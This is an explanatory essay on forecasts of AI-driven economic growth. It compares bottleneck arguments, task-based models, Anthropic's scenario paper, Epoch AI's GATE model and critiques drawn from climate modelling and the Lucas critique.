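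AI that can do only part of the research would have a much smaller effect. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones and co-authors estimate that research output in computer science and statistics could rise as much as 15-fold if AI did all the work that requires no physical activity. In chemistry and biology, where physical bottlenecks limit the gain, it would rise three- or fourfold. If output rose 15-fold in every field and stayed at that level, then with Jones and Tonetti's values for λ and φ, technology would end up about 2.5 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, and growth would return to its old rate. This would be a very large level effect, but growth would explode only if the better technology kept raising research effort.

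### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

The AK model assumes that machines can do every task. The main objection to it applies when machines can do almost all tasks but not every one, and depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks.

Suppose people do all the tasks in an economy, spending equal effort on each, and then half of the tasks become free and unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts produced in each task. Each amount starts at 1, so output starts at 1. When half of the tasks become free, they drop out of the calculation, and output rises to 1/(0.5/1), or 2. If the displaced people all move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, the amount produced in each of those tasks doubles, and output rises to 1/(0.5/2), or 4.

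| Elasticity across tasks | Output if displaced people stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is near zero, the economy needs tasks in almost fixed proportions, so unlimited output from the free tasks can't make up for a shortage in the others. Output still doubles if workers move from the free tasks to the scarce ones, because twice as many people then work on the scarce tasks. At an elasticity of one, extra output from the free tasks can always make up for the others, so there is no bottleneck.

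Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, and at that value even extensive automation yields small gains. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so doing all of that industry's tasks at no cost would raise GDP by less than 2 percent. If AI took over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth. That figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the amount of labour there, the gain would be nearly 50 percent.

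A bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but not necessarily how fast. Suppose 95 percent of tasks become free, with an elasticity of 0.3, and everyone moves to the last 5 percent. Output ends up 72 times as large. If that happened over 15 years, growth would average 33 percent a year, even though people would remain essential forever. Temporary growth from rapid automation is one of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth, along with increasing returns to scale and fast growth in the combined workforce of people and AI. The 72-fold figure is optimistic, since it assumes that former programmers make equally good nurses and electricians and that the automated tasks use no scarce energy or materials, but the example shows that the dispute over bottlenecks is largely about speed.

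Growth also depends on which tasks AI leaves to people. Pascual Restrepo, in a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all economically relevant work), separates bottleneck work, without which output cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which the economy can do without. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and the economy then grows as fast as its computing power, although people may keep some of the supplementary work. The economy could therefore grow very fast even if people still performed live music, but not if only people could repair power lines.

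### What past automation implies

Most papers on explosive growth show what could happen in theory. Jones and Tonetti try to measure how strongly bottlenecks have held back growth, and then project the same process forward. For each industry, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

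The results suggest that automation has been the main source of productivity growth. Machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, so the economy gained each time a task moved from people to machines. If no more tasks had moved after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Yet growth did not accelerate as machines improved, because the tasks that people still did limited output.

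In Epoch AI's GATE model, by contrast, automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks is enough to push growth above 30 percent. One large difference is speed, since the historical change took 73 years.

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation. They run the model with two calibrations. In one, machines keep improving as they have in private business generally. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where automation has been unusually quick.

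| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual result | 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

Growth explodes when the strength of the feedback exceeds one, the same threshold as in the condition for superexponential growth. In the computer calibration, the feedback strength is two, but the explosion still takes about 40 years because people remain essential to some tasks until late in the process. If machines can never take over 3 percent of tasks, growth in both calibrations eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve at those tasks.

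These results differ from Davidson and colleagues' mainly in timing. Both models allow a singularity, one within six years of automating software research and the other after several decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones explains the longer wait. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

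The long-run growth figures are very sensitive to the strength of the feedback. A feedback of 0.95 leads to growth of 19 percent a year, but 0.90 would lead to only 9 percent. Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut formula based on historical data, which puts the feedback for private business at about 0.98 and would imply growth of around 42 percent. No data can measure the feedback that precisely. The forecast for the next few decades depends less on its exact value, because the transition is so slow that incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above their earlier trend.

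ChatGPT's estimates are a bigger weakness. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and much of the evidence that automation drove past growth disappears. Jones and Tonetti report this check themselves, call their measurement "heroic" and label the numbers "preliminary".

Many AI researchers would object that automation is too slow in both calibrations. At the initial rate in the computer calibration, machines take over about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, which would halve them in 17 years. To cut the human share of tasks from 19 percent to 1 percent in a decade, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remainder every year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this kind of objection in reply to Jones and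 Tonetti, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 on the grounds that automation will come earlier than they are willing to consider. The bottleneck argument can't resolve this without a separate estimate of how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks and how quickly firms will let it do them.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They also accept that a textbook growth model with ordinary-looking parameters can produce explosive growth. But they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They stress the uncertainty and say they are not making a forecast, although Moll has bet money that growth will stay below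 15 percent (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

Their argument is that five assumptions must all hold for double-digit growth:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

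The second assumption is the least obvious. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in output of different goods, weighted by spending. If automated goods make up 10 percent of spending and their output doubles in a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent, GDP grows by about 12 percent. But automated goods also get cheaper, and if their share of spending drops to 5 percent, GDP grows by only about 7 percent from the same doubling. Moll and Imas list several places the money could go instead: messy jobs that AI can't fully take over, goods whose buyers value a relationship with a person, and products that need scarce physical inputs.

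This applies the bottleneck argument to what people buy as well as to how firms produce it. Moll and Imas's baseline is still well above the 3.3 percent growth that economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected even under rapid AI progress. Because growth would take time to speed up, the baseline also requires faster growth later. If the economy grows at 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must grow at about 6 percent a year for the next ten to double within 15.

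The list is a useful check against inferring GDP growth directly from AI's capabilities, but the five assumptions are not equally necessary. The AK economy grows at 10 percent with no improvement in technology, so growth just at the threshold doesn't require an explosion in research, though much higher rates would. The effect of cyberattacks on growth would depend on how much damage they did. If they destroyed an extra 2 percent of the capital stock each year, growth in the AK example would fall from 10 to 8 percent.

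Requiring five assumptions to hold at once also makes an outcome sound less likely than it may be. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But they aren't independent. AI that could automate research could probably automate much other work, and high profits from doing so would encourage firms to invest. On the other hand, fast automation could work against the third assumption by reducing the wages that people spend. The chance of double-digit growth therefore depends heavily on how the assumptions are related.

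Moll and Imas also suggest that people in AI may expect so much growth because they are generalising from their own surroundings, engaging in wishful thinking, or falling for the elegance of growth theory. This could explain why some people hold the view, but it is not evidence about the growth rate. Economists could just as easily be generalising from the 2 percent growth they have studied for their whole careers.

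### Whether history supports a tenfold acceleration

Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving and challenged its use of history. Davidson had argued that a jump from 3 percent growth to 30 percent is a tenfold increase, and that growth has increased by at least that much before. Jones replied that the size of the past increase depends almost entirely on how slow one thinks early growth was. A rise to 3 percent is thirtyfold from 0.1 percent, a hundredfold from 0.03 percent, and infinite from zero. By the same reasoning, a past hundredfold increase would support a forecast of 300 percent growth. Jones thinks it is safer to say that growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, and that nobody has seen a rise close to 30 points.

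The objection to using ratios is sound, but Jones's alternative would have failed in 1700. Someone applying it then would have seen that growth had risen by perhaps a tenth of a percentage point over all of earlier history, and would have had to dismiss the possibility of the 3 percent growth that came later. We can't use either measure to predict how large the next acceleration might be.

Jones also wanted readers to understand what 30 percent growth means. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who finds even a century of 3.5 percent growth hard to imagine. The world economy would become about 30 times as large, and Morris doubts that there are enough resources of the kinds we now use. At 30 percent a year, the economy would reach that size in 13 years. This is a reason to expect physical limits to appear early, but growth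 models usually leave them out.

Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they use growth models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. In a debate in Asterisk, *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu's opponent explains that this is dangerous because every model leaves things out, and an omission that was harmless in the original setting may matter in a new one. Besiroglu answers that acceleration is normal over the long run, since farming societies outgrew hunter-gatherers and industrial societies outgrew farmers. He adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Their growth shows that an economy can build factories, roads and housing that fast, but it is weak evidence that research could keep up the same pace, because these countries were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

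The omissions could also make growth forecasts too low. Trammell, in a conversation published as Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, says that the standard equation for research could be wrong in either direction. Once AI removes one obstacle, research may run into another that is missing from the equation. But if AI relieves a shortage that held back past research, the historical figures make ideas look harder to find than they will be. The bottleneck estimates have the same weakness. They describe an economy in which machines took over one or two percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and nobody has observed what happens when machines take over a quarter of them in a year.

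## The case for scenarios without probabilities

The models so far differ most on how fast automation will spread, and no dataset can settle that question. Some economists therefore treat the speed of automation as an assumption and work out what would follow from several speeds, without saying which is most likely. They think a model can show what would have to be true for each future to occur, even though it can't predict which one will.

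Scenarios without probabilities help people who disagree find out where they disagree. By the measure Korinek and colleagues use, AI did about 1.4 percent of the work in the US economy in mid-2026. In their extreme scenario, that share reaches 30 percent by the start of 2030, so it has to multiply by about 2.4 every year. In the substantial scenario it reaches 12 percent, which requires multiplying by 1.85 every year, and in the modest one it reaches 4 percent, which requires multiplying by 1.35. Someone who expects 15 percent economic growth has to defend a rate close to the extreme scenario's, and someone who expects AI to change little has to explain why adoption will be as slow as in the modest scenario.

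The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic gains if customers and investors expect AI to have large effects, and the paper's estimate of how many tasks AI affects comes from records of Claude use. However, the paper gives every equation and parameter value, and economists who doubt explosive growth, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft. The extreme scenario also includes mass unemployment among office workers, an outcome that an AI company would seem to have little reason to advertise.

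### Five assumptions and what follows from them

A scenario in this model is mainly a path for five quantities:

1. the share of tasks that AI can affect
2. how often people use AI for those tasks
3. how much it saves each time
4. how much of that use replaces a worker instead of helping one
5. how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI takes over

The first three are the inputs to the task-based formula and determine the TFP gain. The last two mainly affect how much capital the economy needs and who earns the income.

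| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030, compared with no AI* | | | |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
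| *Levels in 2030* | | | |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario because automation needs capital. If AI reviews a contract alone instead of helping a lawyer do it, the whole payment goes to the owners of software, chips and data centres, even if the review is only slightly cheaper, and the economy needs more of that equipment. If investors would supply any amount of capital at the old rate of return, the substantial scenario's first three inputs would raise TFP by about 3 percent whether AI helped workers or replaced them. GDP would rise by about 5.5 percent if AI only helped workers, but by 10 percent with the scenario's mix of helping and replacing.

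In the extreme scenario, the extra capital also raises GDP by more, because capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent. If we use the average of the two shares, TFP adds 0.13 to the logarithm of GDP, capital adds 0.21, and higher unemployment subtracts 0.05. The total of 0.29 corresponds to a rise of about 34 percent, close to the exact result of 32.4 percent.

These results depend on how readily investors supply capital, which is not one of the five quantities. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns before depreciation. If it grew by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher. So the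 extreme scenario's assumptions about AI don't determine whether the average wage rises or falls.

The unemployment part of the model separates cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, from all others. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. As firms need fewer of these workers, their wages fall slowly, with half of the gap between the actual wage and the one that would keep everyone employed closing in a year. Firms lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage, and those workers look for jobs mostly in other occupations. In normal times, their search there is 17 percent as effective as in their old field. In the extreme scenario, it is 4 percent as effective, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9 percent.

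That figure is sensitive to how quickly wages fall, and Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed value for that speed. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, unemployment would be 24 percent, and those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI. The model is more useful for estimating the total loss to cognitive workers than for predicting how that loss would be split between unemployment and lower wages.

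Several omissions could change the results a good deal. The model has no advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also has no business cycles, financial crises or government response. It leaves out the effect of layoffs on spending, so unemployed office workers never cause further layoffs at the shops and restaurants they used to visit. This omission probably makes unemployment too low in the extreme scenario, where total wages stagnate while income from capital rises by 81 percent. Leaving out spending on data centres has the opposite effect.

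### Why research adds so little in one model and so much in another

The structure of the model guarantees that faster research has only a small effect on labour productivity by 2030, though Korinek and colleagues call it surprising that the effect is below 1 percent even in the extreme scenario. AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so it raises research spending only as much as it raises GDP. A 1 percent increase in that spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 0.35 percent. Those ideas raise output, and therefore research spending, by at most the same 0.35 percent, which leads to another 0.12 percent increase in ideas. Each further round is about a third of the size of the last. The gains also arrive slowly. In the extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI, which would eventually make the stock of ideas about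 10 percent larger, but very little of that increase happens by 2030.

The five quantities change the level of output but not the strength of the feedback, so none of them can make this loop explode. Davidson and colleagues' model reaches a singularity because better technology directly speeds up the research that improves AI. In the scenarios, by contrast, the authors enter AI's progress by hand, as rising values for the tasks it affects and the savings it brings.

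According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide that lets readers choose their own assumptions, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that repeatedly improves itself. The scenario's inputs therefore already include most of the benefit of AI doing AI research. The figure of less than 1 percent for research covers only the added effect of a richer economy spending more on ordinary research, so it isn't evidence that automated research matters little. When two models disagree this much, a useful first check is which quantities each model calculates and which it takes as inputs.

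### A model that works out the automation itself

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) derives automation from investment instead of assuming it. Investment buys chips and funds research on hardware and software, which together determine effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. As output rises, the economy reinvests part of it in more chips and research, and AI takes over more tasks.

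In GATE, digital workers produce most of the growth, much as machines do in the AK model, because an economy can always build more chips. The model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, so its growth does not come from AI discoveries in medicine or materials.

The speed of automation depends mostly on how much training compute AI would need to do every task, and how much more it needs before automation speeds up. It also depends on parameters such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly, and how much people value future consumption. The elasticity of substitution across tasks mattered less than Epoch AI's researchers expected. Its default value works out at about 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. The two models therefore have similar bottlenecks between tasks, and their large difference in growth comes mainly from how quickly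 AI takes over tasks and how many digital workers the economy can build.

With the default settings of Epoch AI's model, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, a result Epoch AI itself calls extremely unlikely. Its researchers added three optional features to make the results more conservative. In one, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research; in another, investors do not know how far automation can go; and in the third, workers who lose their tasks never move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

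In its guide to the model, Epoch AI calls these results "conditional forecasts" rather than its own expectations. GATE assumes that a single planner chooses investment to maximise people's consumption over time. In the default run, this planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Actual spending was far lower, so the default forecast's condition was not met and the 23 percent figure is no longer useful for predicting 2027.

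Epoch AI treats the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but concedes that investors may have noticed something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems better. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, says the model assumes that enough computing power and innovation will eventually automate any task, and that AI without a body can fully replace people even in physical work. A planner certain of both assumptions would invest an enormous amount, but real investors are not certain of them.

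Economists saw the model more as a useful starting point than as a guide to the future. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed it for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of hardware and software and thought a good economics journal could publish it. His main criticism was that the model keeps the relation between people and AI fixed. An AI that begins by doing routine work for an experienced professional may later supervise or replace that professional, and Golub warned that many of the model's qualitative results might not hold if the relation changed in this way.

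Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were harsher in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast on the economics of AI. Both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, before and after reading the paper. They objected that the S-shaped curve that turns computing power into automation has little justification, and that the model uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and pouring a latte. Fradkin valued the model as a way for technologists and economists to see each other's assumptions. Benzell wanted users to set the saving rate directly, because it is hard to follow how the planner's preferences determine it. That would move GATE closer to the approach of Korinek and colleagues, in which the most uncertain quantities are explicit assumptions.

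Epoch AI is reassured that some critics find GATE too aggressive and others find it too conservative. This disagreement supports its advice against extreme confidence, but it doesn't show that the model's numbers are roughly right. A model can omit some important factors that would raise its estimates and others that would lower them, and still be badly wrong in one direction.

### The objection from climate economics

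GATE is presented as an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. Climate models of this kind combine a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate, often to estimate the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The economist Robert Pindyck attacked them in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), and most of his criticisms also apply to models of AI.

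Pindyck first objected that modellers choose some inputs more or less arbitrarily, although the results depend heavily on them. The best example is the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth about $226 today at a rate of 1.5 percent, but only $12 at 4.5 percent. He also argued that the equations linking temperature to economic damage had no real basis in theory or data, and that the models were of no use for assessing the possibility of a catastrophe, which matters most for policy. He thought their worst effect was to give an impression of knowledge and precision that nobody had.

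GATE's curve relating computing power to automation has the same weakness as the damage equations in climate models, because the important part lies beyond anything yet observed. The Anthropic Institute avoids part of this criticism by labeling the guesses in its scenarios as guesses. But it still reports GDP gains to a tenth of a percent, even though changing only the supply of capital moves the extreme result from 21 to 43 percent. The scenarios also leave out catastrophes.

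Defenders of the climate models accepted many of these faults but not the conclusion. In 2017, John Weyant made the case in one article and Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock in another, both published alongside a further critique by Pindyck. They pointed out that a government that regulates emissions has to put some value on the damage, and a model at least lets others criticize and improve the assumptions behind that value. Weyant also stressed that the models help people understand how parts of a problem interact, even when nobody should trust the exact numbers. Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly for their estimates of the likelihood and cost of very bad outcomes. But experts also need some way to get from emissions to damage, and their reasoning is harder to check when they do it in their heads.

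This is a good defence of publishing a model, including one of AI, but a weaker defence of any particular number. Climate modellers can at least check the physical half of their models against more than a century of temperature records, while economists have only a few years of data on how improvements in AI lead to automation. Regulators also need a value for a tonne of carbon, but governments don't need a single official figure for AI's effect on GDP, so there is less reason to accept a poor one.

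### The $44 trillion figure

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to Financial Express, he cited an internal model in which the US economy could grow to $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through it over the next year. That figure comes from the extreme scenario. The figures for the other two scenarios are $36.3 trillion and $34.1 trillion. All three are at 2025 prices.

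Clark stated a condition, but it was much weaker than the scenario's. For GDP to reach $44 trillion in the model, AI must be able to affect half of all tasks by 2030, people must use it in 60 percent of the cases where it could help, and it must more than double productivity each time. Nine-tenths of that use must replace workers, and no new tasks can appear for them. Clark also said the figure followed from the technology continuing to improve. But the share of tasks that AI can affect grows in all three scenarios, so continued progress is no reason to pick the highest one.

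News coverage dropped more of the conditions. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), based on a Reuters story, kept the words "under certain conditions" but said the model forecast that AI could raise output by almost 50 percent. The News' *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* attributed a forecast to the model in its headline and said output could nearly double. The BOL News headline presented the boom as a fact.

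An increase from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion is a little under 50 percent, so "nearly double" is wrong. Even 50 percent overstates AI's effect, because the economy would have grown anyway. Without AI, GDP in the model would be about $33.5 trillion in 2030, so AI adds about $11 trillion, or 32 percent. Financial Express said that the figure "is not a prediction", but it also wrote that AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks in this scenario, when the share is just under half of cognitive work.

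Korinek and colleagues had stated clearly that their scenarios are not predictions and that they attach no probabilities to them, so they are not responsible for the headlines. Still, the lack of probabilities made it easier to mistake the scenarios for predictions, because journalists had no probability to print beside the $44 trillion figure to show readers how seriously to take it. The closest substitute was a remark in Anthropic's guide that some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

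Climate researchers had already argued about whether scenarios need probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a set of emissions scenarios without them in 2000. The next year, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people would supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, so nobody could give them probabilities as physicists can for natural events. Schneider's worry turned out to be justified. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained, also in *Nature*, that many people were treating a later scenario with very high emissions as business as usual, although its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely future.

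A scenario with no probability also can't turn out to be wrong, so even a US GDP of $34 trillion in 2030 would not refute the extreme scenario. Reality need not match any of the three scenarios, although Korinek and colleagues make the bolder claim that future data "will tell us which scenario we are in". Three possible values for each of the five quantities give 243 combinations, and the published scenarios cover only three.

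Some of the other scenarios are quite different from the three main ones. In one that Korinek and colleagues describe in a footnote, AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, and displaced workers have as much trouble changing occupation. No new tasks appear, and capital is scarce. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, yet workers' total income is lower. Protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. A government that prepared only for the three main scenarios would overlook the possibility that growth looks healthy but leaves little to share after those incomes are protected.

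The combinations that people expect are also mixed. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use, and ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 who answered every question. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. This range reflects the opinions of people who mostly have no special knowledge of AI and who were asked about AI rather than GDP. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. Some readers will probably mistake this for a 10 percent chance that the scenario will happen, because they are given no other probability.

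The best defence of leaving out probabilities is that some policies can be justified without them. A government can pass a law now that automatically extends unemployment benefits if unemployment among office workers passes, say, 8 percent. The law would cost almost nothing in the modest and substantial scenarios and would help a great deal in the extreme one. Scenarios are well suited to finding such policies because they show what could go wrong and roughly how large the response must be.

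Other decisions, such as how much to borrow, how many nurses to train or how many power stations to build, have to be made before anyone knows which scenario will happen. For these, the probability of a scenario matters as much as the scenario itself. If the extreme scenario has a 1 percent chance, it adds 0.3 percentage points to the expected gain in GDP. At 10 percent, it adds 3.2 points, twice the gain in the modest scenario.

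## The objection that a changing economy cannot be forecast from its past

A forecaster who puts the chance of the extreme scenario at 1 percent or 10 percent has to reason from what has already happened. Economists and philosophers have given several reasons why this may not work when the economy is changing. Most of them were writing about inflation, business cycles or Marxism rather than AI, and their arguments rule out less than many people who cite them think.

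### How people respond to a new policy or technology

In the early 1970s, governments compared policies by running them through large econometric models, which were sets of equations for spending, investment and wages. Economists had estimated the coefficients from postwar data. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such comparisons gave no useful information, even when the models forecast well. The equations summarise the decisions of people and firms, and those decisions depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what they expect, so it also changes the equations. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

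One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for buying machines. Suppose a machine costs $100, the interest rate is 14 percent and the machine loses 15 percent of its value to wear each year. Owning it for a year then costs $29. A permanent credit of 10 percent makes every machine 10 percent cheaper, so the yearly cost falls to $26.10. But if firms know that the credit will end after a year, they can pay $90 now and own something worth $85 next year, when new machines cost $100 again. The yearly cost is then only $17.60, so firms rush to buy. Economists at the time estimated the effect of tax credits as if firms expected each one to last forever. Lucas calculated that if a credit typically lasted one year and then disappeared for five, its true effect on the stock of machines that firms wanted would be about 4.5 times as large as that method implied.

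Robert Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. In the data, output was higher when inflation was high, so governments seemed able to raise output by accepting more inflation. In his model, output rises with inflation only because sellers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product. If inflation stays high, they come to expect it and output returns to normal.

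Lucas thought these models' short-term forecasts were good and would improve, and that his conclusion only occasionally mattered for them. He also thought economists could predict how people would respond to a fixed rule that everyone understood. By that standard, economists have some hope of predicting the effects of a law that automatically extends unemployment benefits, but little hope of predicting those of a rescue a government improvises after mass layoffs.

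Lucas's argument applies only partly to AI, because he was writing about policy. In a footnote, he treated technological change as a separate reason why equations drift. But his argument does apply to the parts of AI models that describe behaviour, such as how much people save. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, for instance, the gain in GDP depends heavily on how readily investors supply capital. Investors' past behaviour may be a poor guide to this, because they did not expect machines to take over half of all office work.

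Technology can also change a measured relation even if expectations stay the same. Economists often estimate an economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how far firms shift towards machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Suppose machines do 40 percent of tasks, people do the other 60 percent, and neither can do the other's work. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms can respond only by using a little more of what machines make and a little less of what people make, so capital per worker rises by about 5 percent. An economist with data from this period would estimate an economy-wide elasticity of 0.5.

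Now suppose AI becomes able to do a sixth of the tasks that people do, at a cost 5 percent above that of a worker. Firms keep using workers at first because they are cheaper. When wages next rise by 10 percent, firms switch all these tasks to AI, and capital per worker rises by 58 percent. A forecaster who relied on the old data would have expected a rise of 5 percent. The measured economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is almost 5 during the switch, although the elasticity across tasks is still 0.5, and it returns to 0.5 once the tasks have moved.

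The usual reply is that economists should build models from quantities that stay the same when the regime changes. As *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) recounts, Lucas concluded that models for policy analysis need "deep parameters", which describe people's tastes, technology and the available resources. But AI changes the technology that some of these parameters describe.

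Task-based models address this objection by letting the share of tasks that machines can do change over time while holding the elasticity of substitution between tasks fixed. The elasticity should be fairly stable because it depends on how tasks fit together rather than on who does them. For example, an operation needs both surgery and anaesthesia, whether people or machines provide them.

But firms can also change how tasks fit together. If medical scans became almost free, a hospital might scan every patient and do far fewer physical examinations. Past data would not show how well scans can replace examinations, because scans were too expensive for hospitals to try this. The elasticity could therefore rise as AI gets cheaper, and even a moderate rise would greatly weaken the bottlenecks. The task elasticity is more likely to stay fixed than the economy-wide one, but nobody has shown that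 it would do so through price changes as large as AI could cause.

### Shifts in the average

Lucas noticed that professional forecasters already acted as if their equations drifted. They rarely used data from before 1947, they re-estimated their equations often, and when their recent forecasts had been too high, they lowered the next one. The economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had shown that methods that allow for drift forecast well over short periods compared with fixed equations.

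Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a general theory of forecast failure in books such as *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999). They argued that the worst failures come mostly from unforeseen shifts in averages, and much less from badly estimated equations. After a structural break of this kind, a model that fits the past very well keeps forecasting a return to the old average. A crude rule based on the latest figure can then do better.

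Suppose productivity growth has averaged 2 percent a year for decades, with good and bad years in no particular order. A careful economist would find that the best forecast is 2 percent every year. A less careful one would forecast that each year's growth will match the previous year's. Now suppose that average growth rises to 5 percent after year 5.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
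|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth (%) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Model: long-run average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule: same as last year | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the first five years, the model's average error is 0.8 points and the rule's is 1.4. In the next five, the model's average error rises to 3 points, while the rule's stays at 1.4.

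The rule does better because it catches up quickly, but it cannot predict a break and is nearly useless for long-range forecasts. A forecaster who used it after year 9 would expect growth of 4 percent a year from then on, and so a 48 percent rise in output per worker over ten years. A year later, the forecast would be 6 percent growth and a 79 percent rise. Lucas made a similar point about equations that drift over time. Their errors over the next few months can be small even when uncertainty about the long run is unlimited.

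This objection applies most strongly to AI forecasts that extend past growth. Task-based and growth models allow average growth to change, but they often assume that some other average will stay the same. Jones and Tonetti's slower calibration, for instance, assumes that machines will keep taking over tasks at the pace they did between 1950 and 2023. If AI has already sped up that process, the forecast will be too low, however well the model explains the past.

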